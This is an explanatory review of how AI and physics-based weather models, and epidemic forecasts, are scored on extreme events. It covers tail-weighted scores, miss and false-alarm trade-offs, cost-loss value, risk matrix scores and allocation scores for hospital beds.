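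Ólafsdóttir and colleagues argue that wet and dry places should be treated equally because buildings and drains are adapted to local conditions, so 60 mm of rain may do as much harm in a dry town as 300 mm in a wet one. That is a reasonable assumption for a national weather service with users everywhere. It suits an insurer less well if claims rise with each extra millimetre wherever it falls, because errors in the wet town then cost it more.

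## Record heat, cold and wind and the ranking of weather models

Many weather models give a single value for each place and time, such as 39°C, with no predictive distribution. Physics-based models start from an estimate of the current weather and use the equations of the atmosphere to calculate what happens next. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state tends to follow another, and they need far less computing power to make a forecast. They are competitive with physics-based models on average, but researchers disagree about how well they forecast extremes.

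Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded that physics-based models are better at forecasting record heat, cold and wind. Olivetti and Messori (2024) had found AI models marginally better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang, Allen and Lerch scored one set of forecasts in several ways to see how far the choice of measure explains the conflict. (Zhang also led the study that favoured physics.)

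They compared three AI models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The forecasts started at 708 times in 2022 and covered all land outside Antarctica, 1 to 10 days ahead. A record was a value more extreme than any in 1979–2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. All four models started from ECMWF's analyses, which are its estimates of the actual weather, and their forecasts were checked against the same analyses.

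### Three ways to score a single number

The first tail measure is the average squared error on the cases where a record occurred. It leaves out false alarms, so it creates the forecaster's dilemma. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, shows that other ways of selecting cases can fail too. Suppose a weather agency compares systems A and B on heavy rain. If it counts every case where either forecast reaches 20 mm, B's developers can report 20 mm whenever they expect that to beat A's forecast. If it counts only cases where A's forecast reaches 20 mm, A's developers can cap their forecasts at 19.9 mm and avoid the comparison.

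Taggart's alternative, the threshold-weighted squared error, keeps every case but counts only the part of the squared error above a threshold. It provides a sound way to emphasise extremes when scoring single-number forecasts, which Lerch and colleagues could not find. Let x and y be the forecast and the outcome, both measured from the record, so that positive values are beyond it.

| | Penalty |
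|---|---|
| Hit (x and y both positive) | (x − y)² |
| Miss (only y positive) | y² |
| False alarm (only x positive) | x² + 2x\|y\| |
| Neither positive | 0 |

This score is consistent for the mean, which means that no report has a lower expected penalty than the mean of the forecaster's distribution. Consistency is the equivalent of propriety for single-number forecasts. If that mean is below the record, any other value below the record has the same expected penalty.

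Suppose the record is 40°C and the forecaster believes tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed with mean 39°C and standard deviation 2°C, which gives a 31% chance of breaking the record. The table shows the expected penalties for three reports the forecaster could make. The last is a random draw from the forecaster's distribution, which is roughly what a single run of an ideal physics-based model would give.

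| Report | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, records only | Taggart's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39°C, the mean | 4.0 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| 41.3°C, the mean of temperatures above 40°C | 9.2 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| A random draw | 8.0 | 10.3 | 2.5 |

Developers usually train AI models to minimise squared or absolute error, which pushes their forecasts toward a mean or median. Scoring by squared error therefore favours these models. With the third measure, the threshold-weighted potential CRPS, the evaluator tries to remove this advantage by recalibrating each model's forecasts before scoring them with the threshold-weighted CRPS. Isotonic distributional regression turns each forecast into a predictive distribution, using the outcomes that followed that model's forecasts at the same grid cell. It requires only that a higher forecast never gives a lower chance of exceeding any level. If a cell had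 one heat record in the year, and the forecast for that occasion was the tenth highest relative to the record, the ten highest forecasts would each become a 10% chance of a record.

This method uses only the order of the forecasts, so a constant 3°C cold bias does not worsen a model's score. The score is "potential" because the forecasts are recalibrated on the same outcomes used to score them. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* recalibrates HRES and Pangu-Weather on 2018–19 data and scores them on 2020 data to test how much of the potential is achievable. The two models' ranking mostly stayed the same at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but the gap between potential and achieved scores generally widened at more extreme thresholds.

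### How the rankings change

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Squared error, all cases | HRES slightly ahead at one day; Aurora best for temperature after that |
| Squared error, records only | HRES generally best for heat, cold and wind at all lead times |
| Threshold-weighted potential CRPS | No consistent winner; Aurora best for heat at ten days, and Aurora and GraphCast ahead of HRES for cold at medium and long lead times |
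| Taggart's score | Aurora generally best; HRES well behind all three AI models at longer lead times |

Pangu-Weather was generally last on the first three measures, yet at longer lead times it often beat both HRES and GraphCast on Taggart's score.

Biegert and colleagues conclude that HRES's advantage on records appears only on the measure that ignores false alarms. This explains why Zhang's study differs from *Towards Fair Comparisons*, which uses the potential CRPS and finds GraphCast ahead of HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time. It doesn't explain why Olivetti and Messori's results differ from Zhang's, because they also relied mainly on errors in observed extremes. Their milder definition of an extreme may be part of the reason. The advantage also depends on the area covered. When Biegert and colleagues included the oceans and Antarctica, Aurora beat HRES on heat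 records at all lead times, even on the measure that ignores false alarms.

HRES gives one possible future, while an AI model gives something like an average, which smooths out extremes. This difference is a common explanation for the advantage of HRES, but it can't account for all of it. In the example above, the random draw does worse than the mean on record days because it adds its own random error to the error of the mean. Something else must also have favored HRES, such as better information at short range, a bias toward extremes, or outcome data from its own forecasting system. The AI forecasts may also have been more muted than a true mean.

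### Misses and false alarms

To explain the rankings, Biegert and colleagues counted how often each model forecast a record. They report the miss rate, the false alarm ratio and the frequency bias, which is the number of records forecast divided by the number observed. A frequency bias above 1 means the model forecasts too many records. The last two columns give the share of each model's Taggart score that comes from misses and from false alarms.

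| Record | Model | Miss rate | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias | Score from misses | Score from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 7% | 86% |
| Heat | Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 60% | 31% |
| Heat | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 28% | 59% |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 58% | 19% |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 | 19% | 65% |
| Cold | Pangu-Weather | 94% | 43% | 0.10 | 82% | 9% |
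| Cold | GraphCast | 70% | 37% | 0.48 | 40% | 35% |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 | 57% | 10% |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 | 15% | 77% |
| Wind | Pangu-Weather | 96% | 76% | 0.18 | 68% | 28% |
| Wind | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 | 59% | 33% |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 | 82% | 6% |

For every 100 heat records on land, HRES correctly predicts 53 and gives 99 false alarms, while Aurora correctly predicts 27 and gives 11 false alarms. HRES therefore correctly predicts 26 more records but gives 88 more false alarms. In the cost-loss model, a user who acts on every forecast of a record does better with HRES if their action threshold is below about 0.23. The frequency bias of HRES for heat records is 1.52 on land but 0.36 over the whole globe, where it predicts too few records rather than too many.

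Taggart's score gives the larger penalty to false alarms, the error that HRES makes more often. If the record is 40°C, a forecast of 38°C when the temperature reaches 42°C is a miss, with a penalty of 4. A forecast of 42°C when the temperature reaches only 38°C is a false alarm, with a penalty of 12. The ordinary squared error is 16 in both cases.

This is because the score, as Taggart shows, averages the losses of people who each act when the forecast passes their own threshold, here any temperature above 40°C. For squared error, each person's loss is proportional to the distance between that threshold and the outcome. Someone who acts at 41°C loses 1 unit in the miss, because the outcome was 1°C above their threshold, and 3 units in the false alarm, because the outcome was 3°C below it.

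Biegert and colleagues warn against treating the three-to-one ratio as an economic cost. For the town with the flood barrier, a miss was 49 times as bad as a false alarm. A consistent score that concentrates on the tail can still favour the wrong model for someone who mainly fears misses.

They also split Taggart's score into miscalibration and discrimination. Discrimination was similar for all the models, though Pangu-Weather's was consistently the lowest. Most of the difference between models came from miscalibration, which rose sharply with lead time for HRES. Here, a model is calibrated if the outcomes average to the forecast value when it forecasts a value beyond the record. Even an ideal single run would fail this test because its most extreme values are partly due to chance, so some of HRES's miscalibration comes from its being a single run.

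If the models contain similar information, a user may be able to correct much of the difference between them by adjusting the forecast value at which they act, and that choice could matter more than which model they use. For example, someone relying on Aurora could prepare when its forecast comes within a degree of the record, which would catch more records but cause more false alarms.

### Ensembles and the choice of outcome data

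Comparing one ensemble with another avoids comparing an average with a single run. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. For forecasts of record heat three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores were 21% and 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Post-processing improved the physics-based ensemble's score by 14%.

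The miss rate, meaning the share of records hotter than every ensemble member, was similar for WeatherNext 2 (9–17%, depending on the lead time) and the post-processed ensemble (9–16%). It was 39–45% for the raw physics-based ensemble. The post-processed ensemble kept its misses low partly by predicting too many records, which the Brier score penalises but the miss rate doesn't. Only 72% as many records occurred as its probabilities implied, compared with 97% for WeatherNext 2.

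These results depend on which data set the forecasts are checked against. The main alternative to ECMWF's operational analyses is ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that developers use to train most AI models. Wessel and colleagues found 795,818 cases of record heat in the operational analyses for 2022 and 622,799 in ERA5, but only 317,268 were in both. With ERA5 as the reference, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. With measurements from 5,778 weather stations as the reference, the AI ensembles were ahead again, by 7% and 10%.

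*Beyond the record* reports a similar reversal for single-value forecasts of 2020. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another AI model, FuXi, had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records two days ahead when the forecasts were scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when they were scored against the operational analyses. HRES had the smallest errors on wind records with both datasets.

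The same study shows that a tail score can improve mainly through cases where no extreme event occurs. For heat records two days ahead in 2022, WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted CRPS was 20.8% better than that of the physics-based ensemble. About 99% of the improvement came from cases without a record, and on the record cases alone its ordinary CRPS was 3.1% worse. Giving little probability to records that don't happen is a real skill, but the 20.8% is poor evidence that forecasts of the records themselves improved. On the deepest cold records, by contrast, WeatherNext 2's tail score was about half that of the physics-based ensemble, so that gain did come from the record events.

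### Heavy rain in slightly the wrong place

Location errors also make rain forecasts harder to score. If a detailed model predicts a storm of the right strength but 10 km from where it occurs, scoring at each rain gauge penalises the model twice, for a false alarm in one place and a miss in the other. A smoother model that predicts no storm is penalised only once, for the miss.

Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, compared a version of GraphCast with HRRR, an American physics-based model with a much finer grid of 3 km. They treated all the forecast values in an area around each gauge as an ensemble. They evaluated forecasts up to 48 hours ahead against six-hour rain totals at US weather stations, covering 973 days from January 2022 to August 2024. Their threshold-weighted CRPS counted only rain above each station's 99th percentile.

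With only the nearest grid value, GraphCast had the better tail score at every lead time. With areas of about the same size for both models, HRRR had the better tail score at short lead times but not at longer ones, and the better ordinary CRPS at every lead time. The smaller of the two areas, about 21 by 27 km, contains 63 HRRR values but only one GraphCast value, so HRRR supplies a distribution and GraphCast a single number. This probably helps HRRR, since the CRPS penalises a single number for expressing no uncertainty.

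GraphCast also predicted heavy rain much less often than the gauges recorded it. Loveday and Hertneky therefore recalibrated both models and compared them again to measure discrimination alone. HRRR was better at identifying heavy rain six hours ahead, but its advantage faded at longer lead times. As with the temperature and wind records, the models differed greatly in how often they predicted extremes but showed no lasting difference in how informative their forecasts were.

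### Why the usual ratios fail for rarer events

Miss rates and false alarm ratios are hard to compare between events of different rarity. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, show this with 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the rainfall threshold, the hit rate and the false alarm rate fell toward zero, while the odds ratio, (hits × correct negatives)/(misses × false alarms), grew toward infinity.

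To see why, let p be the frequency of the event, and suppose the forecaster predicts it exactly as often as it occurs. Random forecasts would then score hits in a share p² of all cases. For real forecasts of rare events, the share is typically close to

κp^β,

where κ and β are constants and β is between 1 and 2 if the forecasts are better than random. The hit rate is this share divided by p, or κp^(β−1), so it shrinks to zero whenever β is above 1. The Eskdalemuir results suggest a β of about 1.2. The next table uses that value with κ = 1. The critical success index is hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms.

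| Event frequency | Hit rate | Hit rate minus false alarm rate | Critical success index | Odds ratio | Extremal dependence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 40 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 108 | 0.69 |
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 447 | 0.68 |
| 0.01% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 2,238 | 0.67 |

*Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) favours Peirce's score, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, because, unlike the critical success index, it doesn't depend explicitly on how often the event occurs. It can therefore be used to compare a quiet year with a stormy one when the forecasting problem is otherwise the same. But raising the threshold makes the problem harder, and Peirce's score then falls with the hit rate.

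Ferro and Stephenson's solution is to measure how fast performance declines as events become rarer. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, the extremal dependence index is

EDI = (log F − log H)/(log F + log H).

It is 0 for random forecasts and at most 1. For rare events it approaches 2/β − 1, which is 0.67 in the table. A symmetric version, SEDI, adds terms so that swapping the labels "event" and "non-event" makes no difference:

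SEDI = [log F − log H − log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)]/[log F + log H + log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)].

Both improve on a 2008 index that gave a perfect score to anyone who always predicted the event. EDI still has a similar weakness, since it equals 1 whenever there are no misses and some correct negatives, however many false alarms there are.

Neither index measures frequency bias. Ferro and Stephenson tell users to recalibrate first, by moving the forecast cut-off until the model predicts as many events as occur, and to report the original bias separately. Recalibrating the heat-record forecasts would remove the difference in bias between HRES (1.52) and Aurora (0.38). Yes-or-no forecasts like Finley's can't be recalibrated this way because they have no cut-off to move.

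The limiting value also does not depend on κ. If two models have the same β but one has twice the κ, that model catches twice as many of the rarest events, yet each index approaches the same value for both models. Neither index accounts for how far an event exceeds the threshold or what a miss costs compared with a false alarm.

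## Frost and heat protection and the cost of acting on a forecast

Evaluators can measure the costs of misses and false alarms directly by calculating what people would pay if they acted on the forecasts. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) does this for two 50-member ensembles over Europe in 2021, up to 15 days ahead. One is ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and the other is from ArchesWeatherGen ("Arches"), a machine-learning system trained on ERA5. The paper evaluates them on three tasks, which are protecting crops from frost, protecting people from heat, and bidding to supply wind power.

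### One frost decision

In the frost task, a farmer decides whether to protect a crop. The whole crop dies if the temperature falls to θ or below, none of it dies at θ + 3°C or above, and the damage changes linearly in between. Let d be the share of the crop that an unprotected farmer would lose. A number r between 0 and 1 sets the stakes:

cost without protection = 10r × d,
cost with protection = 10(1 − r) × (1 − d).

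Protection costs nothing if the whole crop would have died, so these costs, like the elementary loss, include only the expense beyond that of perfect foresight. Protecting is cheaper on average when the expected value of d is above 1 − r, so the action threshold is c = 1 − r.

Suppose θ is 0°C and r is 0.6, so c is 0.4. Of the 50 ensemble members, 20 predict 0°C or below, 10 predict 1.5°C and 20 predict 3°C or above. The expected value of d is (20 + 10 × ½)/50 = 0.5. The expected cost is 6 × 0.5 = 3 without protection and 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2 with it, so the farmer protects the crop. If the temperature turns out to be 2°C, d is ⅓ and the farmer's cost is 4 × ⅔ = 2.67.

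Raeth and Ludwig record the incurred cost, 2.67, and the gap of 0.67 between it and the expected cost. The incurred cost, like the town's bill for the barrier, is a proper score. The gap is meant to measure decision calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in a 2021 paper. Forecasts are decision calibrated if the expected cost of the chosen actions matches the incurred cost on average, so a farmer can use them to budget for losses.

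However, Raeth and Ludwig average the absolute gaps of individual forecasts, because comparing average costs can hide large errors that cancel out. Even perfect probabilities therefore have a gap. If the ensemble in the example is exactly right, the farmer pays 0 on 40% of such nights, 2 on 20% and 4 on 40%. The average cost is 2, as expected, but the average gap is 1.6.

The gap can also reward overconfidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing the whole crop and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The same farmer won't protect the crop, and the average gap for the honest forecast is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 5.4 = 1.08. A forecast of 0% leads to the same action and cost, but its average gap is only 0.6. The plain distance |p − y| has the same flaw. The Arches ensemble was somewhat too narrow, so overconfidence may explain part of its advantage on the gap, and the incurred costs are better evidence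 than the gap.

### What the two systems cost

The table compares Arches with the physics-based ensemble. Raeth and Ludwig varied θ, the temperature at which the harm reaches its maximum, from −4 to 4°C for frost and from 30 to 38°C for heat.

| Task | Days ahead | CRPS | Cost gap with Arches | Incurred cost with Arches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, low θ | 15 | Similar | Up to 19% smaller | Up to 15% lower |
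| Frost, higher θ | 15 | Similar | Up to 15% larger | Up to 11% higher |
| Heat, high θ | 10 | Similar | Up to 18% smaller | Up to 9% lower |
| Wind power | 1 to 15 | Similar, but slightly worse at one day | Small differences in both directions | Slightly lower |

On these figures, a farmer whose crop dies only in severe cold would do better with Arches, and one with a delicate crop would do better with the physics-based ensemble. The CRPS does not help either farmer choose. The comparison of cost gaps also changed with r for frost and with the region for heat. Arches did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe, where temperatures in many places never came close enough to the highest thresholds for either system to trigger protection.

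In the wind task, an operator promises one of ten levels of output or switches the turbines off, and pays a penalty for any shortfall. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that the systems differed little here because the operator's choice depends on the whole range of wind speeds, and errors cost about the same throughout that range. If so, the task would test much the same thing as the CRPS. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture, and three tasks are too few to test it. The wind results also show another weakness of the cost gap. Switching off has a fixed cost, so its gap is always zero. The gap shrank at long lead times simply because uncertain forecasts made switching off the best choice more often.

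The frost decision depends on a much smaller part of the forecast. With F(z) as the forecast probability of a temperature at or below z, the expected value of d is

⅓ ∫ F(z) dz, taken from z = θ to θ + 3.

Only the forecast probabilities within this 3°C band affect the farmer's choice, while the CRPS adds up errors at every temperature. A threshold-weighted CRPS with all its weight on the band would use the same part of the forecast as the farmer does. Raeth and Ludwig did not calculate one, so we don't know whether it would have predicted which system was cheaper. Its ranking might have matched changes in the cheaper system as θ varied, but not as r varied, because the ranking is the same for every r. The study is evidence against choosing a system by the unweighted CRPS, but it doesn't show how much of the problem a tail weight would solve.

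### How far to trust the costs

Raeth and Ludwig checked the physics-based ensemble against ECMWF's operational analyses and Arches against ERA5. *GenCast* did the same, and the aim is to compare each system with the kind of data it starts from. But if one data set has fewer nights below −4°C, the system checked against it will have lower frost costs even if its forecasts are no better. Switching between these data sets reversed the ranking of ensembles on record heat, so the difference in data could plausibly account for some of the 15%.

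The percentages are also the largest differences among many combinations of θ and r, and they come from a single year. The forecasts had a grid spacing of 1.5 degrees, or about 170 km from north to south, which is far too coarse to show frost in a particular valley.

The differences could have arisen because one system was too warm or too cold. Raeth and Ludwig think this is unlikely to be the main cause, because the PIT histograms showed no systematic bias at 10 to 15 days and the differences remained when both kinds of error cost the same. But a histogram that combines all nights could show no bias even if a system was too warm on cold nights and too cold on mild ones.

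They invented the cost functions because they found no published ones for weather decisions, and they say they aimed to represent plausible users rather than real ones. Their plots of the frost and heat gaps against lead time use r = 0.6, which corresponds to an action threshold of 0.4. The orchard owners in Richardson's list had cost-loss ratios of 0.02 to 0.05, which correspond to r between 0.95 and 0.98. The results at r = 0.6 may therefore have little relevance to growers who protect their crops even when the risk of frost is small.

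Economists had studied the frost decision in more detail decades earlier. Baquet, Halter and Conklin (1976), in *The Value of Frost Forecasting*, simulated orchard operators with different prior information and attitudes to risk. They estimated that the US Weather Service's frost forecasts were worth an average of $5.39 per acre per day, or $4.73 for operators who cared only about profit. Perfect forecasts would have been worth an average of $8.57. Raeth and Ludwig's farmers likewise care only about average cost.

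Their farmers also trust the forecast completely and always choose the cheapest action, which real growers may not do. *Value of Weather Information* examined how fruit growers in Washington State's Yakima Valley decided when to protect their orchards, and compared this with an earlier model of how they should decide. Without similar evidence about today's users, the incurred costs show what a forecast could be worth to an ideal user, but not necessarily to a real one.

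### Training a model on the cost

If the cost of a decision is a proper score, developers can train a model on it. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, minimised

(1 − w) × CRPS + w × incurred cost,

after putting both parts on the same scale. The CRPS is needed because many different forecasts lead to the same action. When they trained a model on the cost alone in an artificial task, its actions stayed close to the best ones but its predictive distribution fell apart.

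They then tried the method on bids from a Norwegian offshore wind farm. The costliest error is to promise full output just before a storm forces the turbines to shut down. This happens at wind speeds above about 22 metres per second, or in 5% of cases. With w = 0.9, the CRPS in very strong winds improved by 12% and the incurred cost by 11%. But they selected these cases by the observed wind speed, which creates the forecaster's dilemma. Over all cases, the incurred cost barely changed. In a second task, frost protection in Berlin, the cost was also mostly unchanged, and the CRPS worsened as w increased.

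Raeth and Ludwig argue that a tail-weighted score can't replace this method, because its weights are fixed while the part of the forecast that matters changes with the action. An operator expecting light winds needs accuracy at different speeds from one expecting a storm. The argument is a good one when applied to wind bids but weaker for frost, where a farmer with a given θ always needs accuracy over the same few degrees. Raeth and Ludwig did not train a model on a tail-weighted score for comparison, so neither of their studies shows how the two approaches compare.

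### Relative economic value

A weather service with thousands of users can't write a cost function for each of them. Relative economic value needs only the cost-loss ratio c, and the service can plot it for every c at once:

V(c) = (E_climate − E_forecast)/(E_climate − E_perfect).

Each E is a user's average expense, and E_climate is the cheaper of always protecting and never protecting. Finley's tornado forecasts give these values:

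| Cost-loss ratio c | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative economic value | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.20 | −0.06 |

Richardson shows that the curve always peaks where c equals the frequency of the event, here 1.8%, and that the height of the peak is Peirce's score.

Probability forecasts benefit more users because each user can act at a different probability. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single one-day forecast of unusually warm conditions had value for cost-loss ratios from 0.06 to 0.56, while an ensemble had value from 0.01 to 0.71. Users with very low ratios are still hard to help. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that its models struggled to provide value below 0.01 for rain and wind. Ensemble size can be part of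 the difficulty, because the raw share of 50 members can't express a probability between 0 and 2%. Richardson calculates that for an event with a frequency of 1%, users with low ratios could gain from ensembles of several hundred members. An evaluator using the Brier score would see little reason to use more than 30 to 50 members.

A user can read the value at their own c off the curve, but an evaluator who wants one number has to decide how much weight to give each c. The Brier skill score, the percentage improvement in Brier score over a constant forecast of the event's frequency, gives the total saving for users whose values of c are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as a share of what perfect forecasts would save them. ECMWF's five-day forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which occurred 2% of the time, had a peak value of about 0.6 but a Brier skill score of only 0.06.

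Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, extend this reading to the CRPS. They call its skill score perhaps the simplest single measure of a forecasting system's overall value for decisions, because it covers every cost-loss ratio and every outcome threshold. But the score weights each threshold in proportion to o(1 − o), where o is how often the threshold is exceeded, so a rainfall total exceeded on half of all days has about 25 times the weight of one exceeded on 1% of days. A forecasting system can therefore have a high overall value and still be of little use to someone preparing for rare floods.

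### The risk matrix score

A warning service often has to judge several levels of danger together, while a curve of relative economic value covers only one event. Taggart and Wilke developed the risk matrix score for services like the one in Sydney, with several outcome thresholds and several action thresholds. It extends the FIRM score that Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths proposed in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*. For each outcome threshold i and action threshold j, the score adds an elementary loss with its own weight:

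score = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ℓ_cⱼ(pᵢ, yᵢ),

where pᵢ is the forecast probability of passing level i and yᵢ is 1 if the outcome passes it. This is a version, for a short list of thresholds, of the joint weight on z and c that the barrier example called for.

Taggart and Wilke illustrate the choice of weights with a fictional river town. For each level, the residents say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which sets the action threshold. They then say how important each decision is. The last two columns follow from their answers.

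| River level | What happens | Miss compared with false alarm | Action threshold | Weight | Penalty for a miss | Penalty for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | A causeway floods | Equally bad | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 m | The primary school closes | 3 times as bad | 25% | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 6 m | Floodwater cuts off a third of the town | 4 times as bad | 20% | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Suppose a forecaster gives these levels probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The town prepares for 4 metres but not for 6. If the river peaks at 3.5 metres, the forecaster's penalty is 0.75 for the unnecessary school closure. If it reaches 6.2 metres, the penalty is 8.

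All other combinations of river level and action threshold have a weight of zero here because they don't affect the warning. Taggart and Wilke call this special case the warning score. Bad probabilities that leave the warnings unchanged don't affect this score, just as they don't affect what the town pays for the barrier. In a simulation of a million heat forecasts, one forecaster reported the wrong probability band whenever this didn't change the warning. That forecaster had the same warning score as an honest colleague, but a risk matrix score with equal weights more than three times as high as the colleague's.

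When residents cannot estimate their losses, Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths suggest weighting each level by one divided by its frequency, so that errors at common levels do not dominate the score. They loosely followed this rule in scoring 78,713 rain forecasts for New South Wales, with a weight of 1 for the 50 mm level, a weight of 4 for the 100 mm level, and an action threshold of 25%. An automated system and the official forecasts, which meteorologists edit by hand, had almost the same score, but misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalty and 49% of the official one. The automated system warned of more than 100 mm on 27 of the 114 occasions when it fell. The official forecasts did so on 65, but they also gave many more false alarms. A lower action threshold would penalise misses more heavily relative to false alarms, so the near tie depends on the choice of 25%.

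Rankings can also change with the weights. Taggart and Wilke scored warnings from three systems at 177 rain gauges for the extreme rain that Tropical Cyclone Jasper brought to Queensland in December 2023. ECMWF's ensemble scored better than the Australian one when all weights were equal, but worse when all the weight was on whether the lowest level had at least a 10% chance. A single day can't show which system is better, but it does show how easily an evaluator could pick weights to favour one of them. Taggart and Wilke therefore want the service to set the weights before any evaluation and, ideally, to tell the forecasters what they are.

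## Hospital demand in an epidemic and a score built from an allocation

Hospitals in an epidemic may all need the same ventilators, oxygen and staff, so a forecast for one region affects what the others receive. A farmer's decision to protect a crop from frost does not limit others in this way. During the COVID-19 pandemic, short-term forecasts helped guide the allocation of medical resources and plan for surges in hospital demand, according to *Behind the Model*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024) propose grading forecasts by how well a planner could have used them to divide a limited supply of resources.

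### The weighted interval score

Epidemic forecasters usually publish a few quantiles instead of a full predictive distribution. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many research teams, asked for 23 quantiles: the median and the ends of 11 intervals, the narrowest meant to contain the outcome 10% of the time and the widest 98%. The logarithmic score needs a full distribution, so Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, described ways to score the intervals. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls one of them, the weighted interval score (WIS), the de facto standard for epidemic forecasts.

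For an interval from l to u that should miss the outcome with probability α, the interval score is

IS_α = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of y outside the interval).

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% interval of 100 to 200 admissions, so α is 0.2. If 150 patients arrive, the penalty is 100, the width of the interval. If 230 arrive, it is 100 + 10 × 30 = 400. The WIS combines the 11 intervals with the median m:

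WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (α_k/2) IS_α_k] / 11.5.

With these weights, the WIS is the plain average of the quantile scores at all 23 levels. It approximates the CRPS, which is the average of the same scores over every level from 0 to 1. How a forecaster distributes probability beyond the 99% quantile has no effect on the WIS.

Each quantile score also corresponds to a decision about how many beds to buy. If a bed costs C and each patient without one brings a loss L, a hospital should keep adding beds as long as the chance of needing the next one is above C/L. It therefore buys beds up to the 1 − C/L quantile of its forecast. The WIS averages over hospitals with many values of C/L. Gerding and colleagues point out that Bracher's group chose the weights to approximate the CRPS rather than to match any public health decision.

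### Dividing a fixed stock

In the allocation problem, the planner can't buy more. There are K units to share out, region i receives xᵢ and turns out to need yᵢ, and the loss is the total unmet need,

Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ), with the xᵢ adding up to K.

Suppose the planner moves one bed from region i to region j. Expected unmet need rises in i by the probability that i would have used the bed, and falls in j by the probability that j will use it. If these probabilities differ, the planner can improve the split by moving beds to the region with the higher one. The best split therefore makes the chance of running short the same everywhere, which means that each region receives the same quantile of its own forecast:

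xᵢ = Fᵢ⁻¹(τ), with τ chosen so that Σ Fᵢ⁻¹(τ) = K.

This solution has long been familiar in inventory management. The shared chance of running short, 1 − τ, works like the action threshold C/L in the purchase problem, except that it depends on scarcity rather than on a price.

Some need will go unmet even with perfect foresight if the total exceeds the stock. Gerding and colleagues subtract that part, which gives the allocation score:

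S(F, y; K) = Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ) − max(0, Σ yᵢ − K).

Since the planner hands out the whole stock, the score equals the smaller of the total shortage and the total surplus across regions. It counts the units that went unused in one region while another could have used them.

Like the town's bill for the flood barrier, the score is calculated from the action that is best under the forecast, so it is proper but not strictly proper. Subtracting the unavoidable part doesn't change this, because the forecaster can't influence that part.

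### Two regions

Suppose the need for beds follows an exponential distribution in each of two regions, with a mean of 100 in North and 400 in South. (The figures come from an example by Gerding and colleagues, multiplied by 100.) The chance of needing more than x beds is e^(−x/100) in North and e^(−x/400) in South, so the two regions are equally likely to run short when South has four times as many beds as North. A stock of 500 beds is then split into 100 for North and 400 for South, and a stock of 1,000 into 200 and 800.

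North then needs 100 beds and South needs 1,000. With a stock of 1,000, South is 200 short and North has 100 to spare, so the score is 100. With a stock of 500, South is 600 short but North has none to spare, so the score is zero. The allocation score can therefore be perfect even in a disaster, so an evaluator interested in extreme epidemics should report the total unmet need as well.

A forecaster who doubles both means, to 200 and 800, produces the same splits and the same allocation scores. If the original forecast was right, this error makes the expected CRPS a third worse in each region and would badly mislead anyone deciding how many beds to buy. The allocation score mainly tests whether a forecast gets the regions right relative to one another.

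An error in the tail may also make no difference. Suppose a second forecaster agrees with the correct forecast below 800 beds in South but moves the entire 13.5% chance of needing more than 800 to exactly 800.

| Stock | Chance of running short in each region, correct forecast | Split between North and South, correct forecast | Split, capped forecast | Expected unmet need, correct forecast | Expected unmet need, capped forecast |
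|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 37% | 100 and 400 | 100 and 400 | 184 | 184 |
| 1,000 | 14% | 200 and 800 | 200 and 800 | 68 | 68 |
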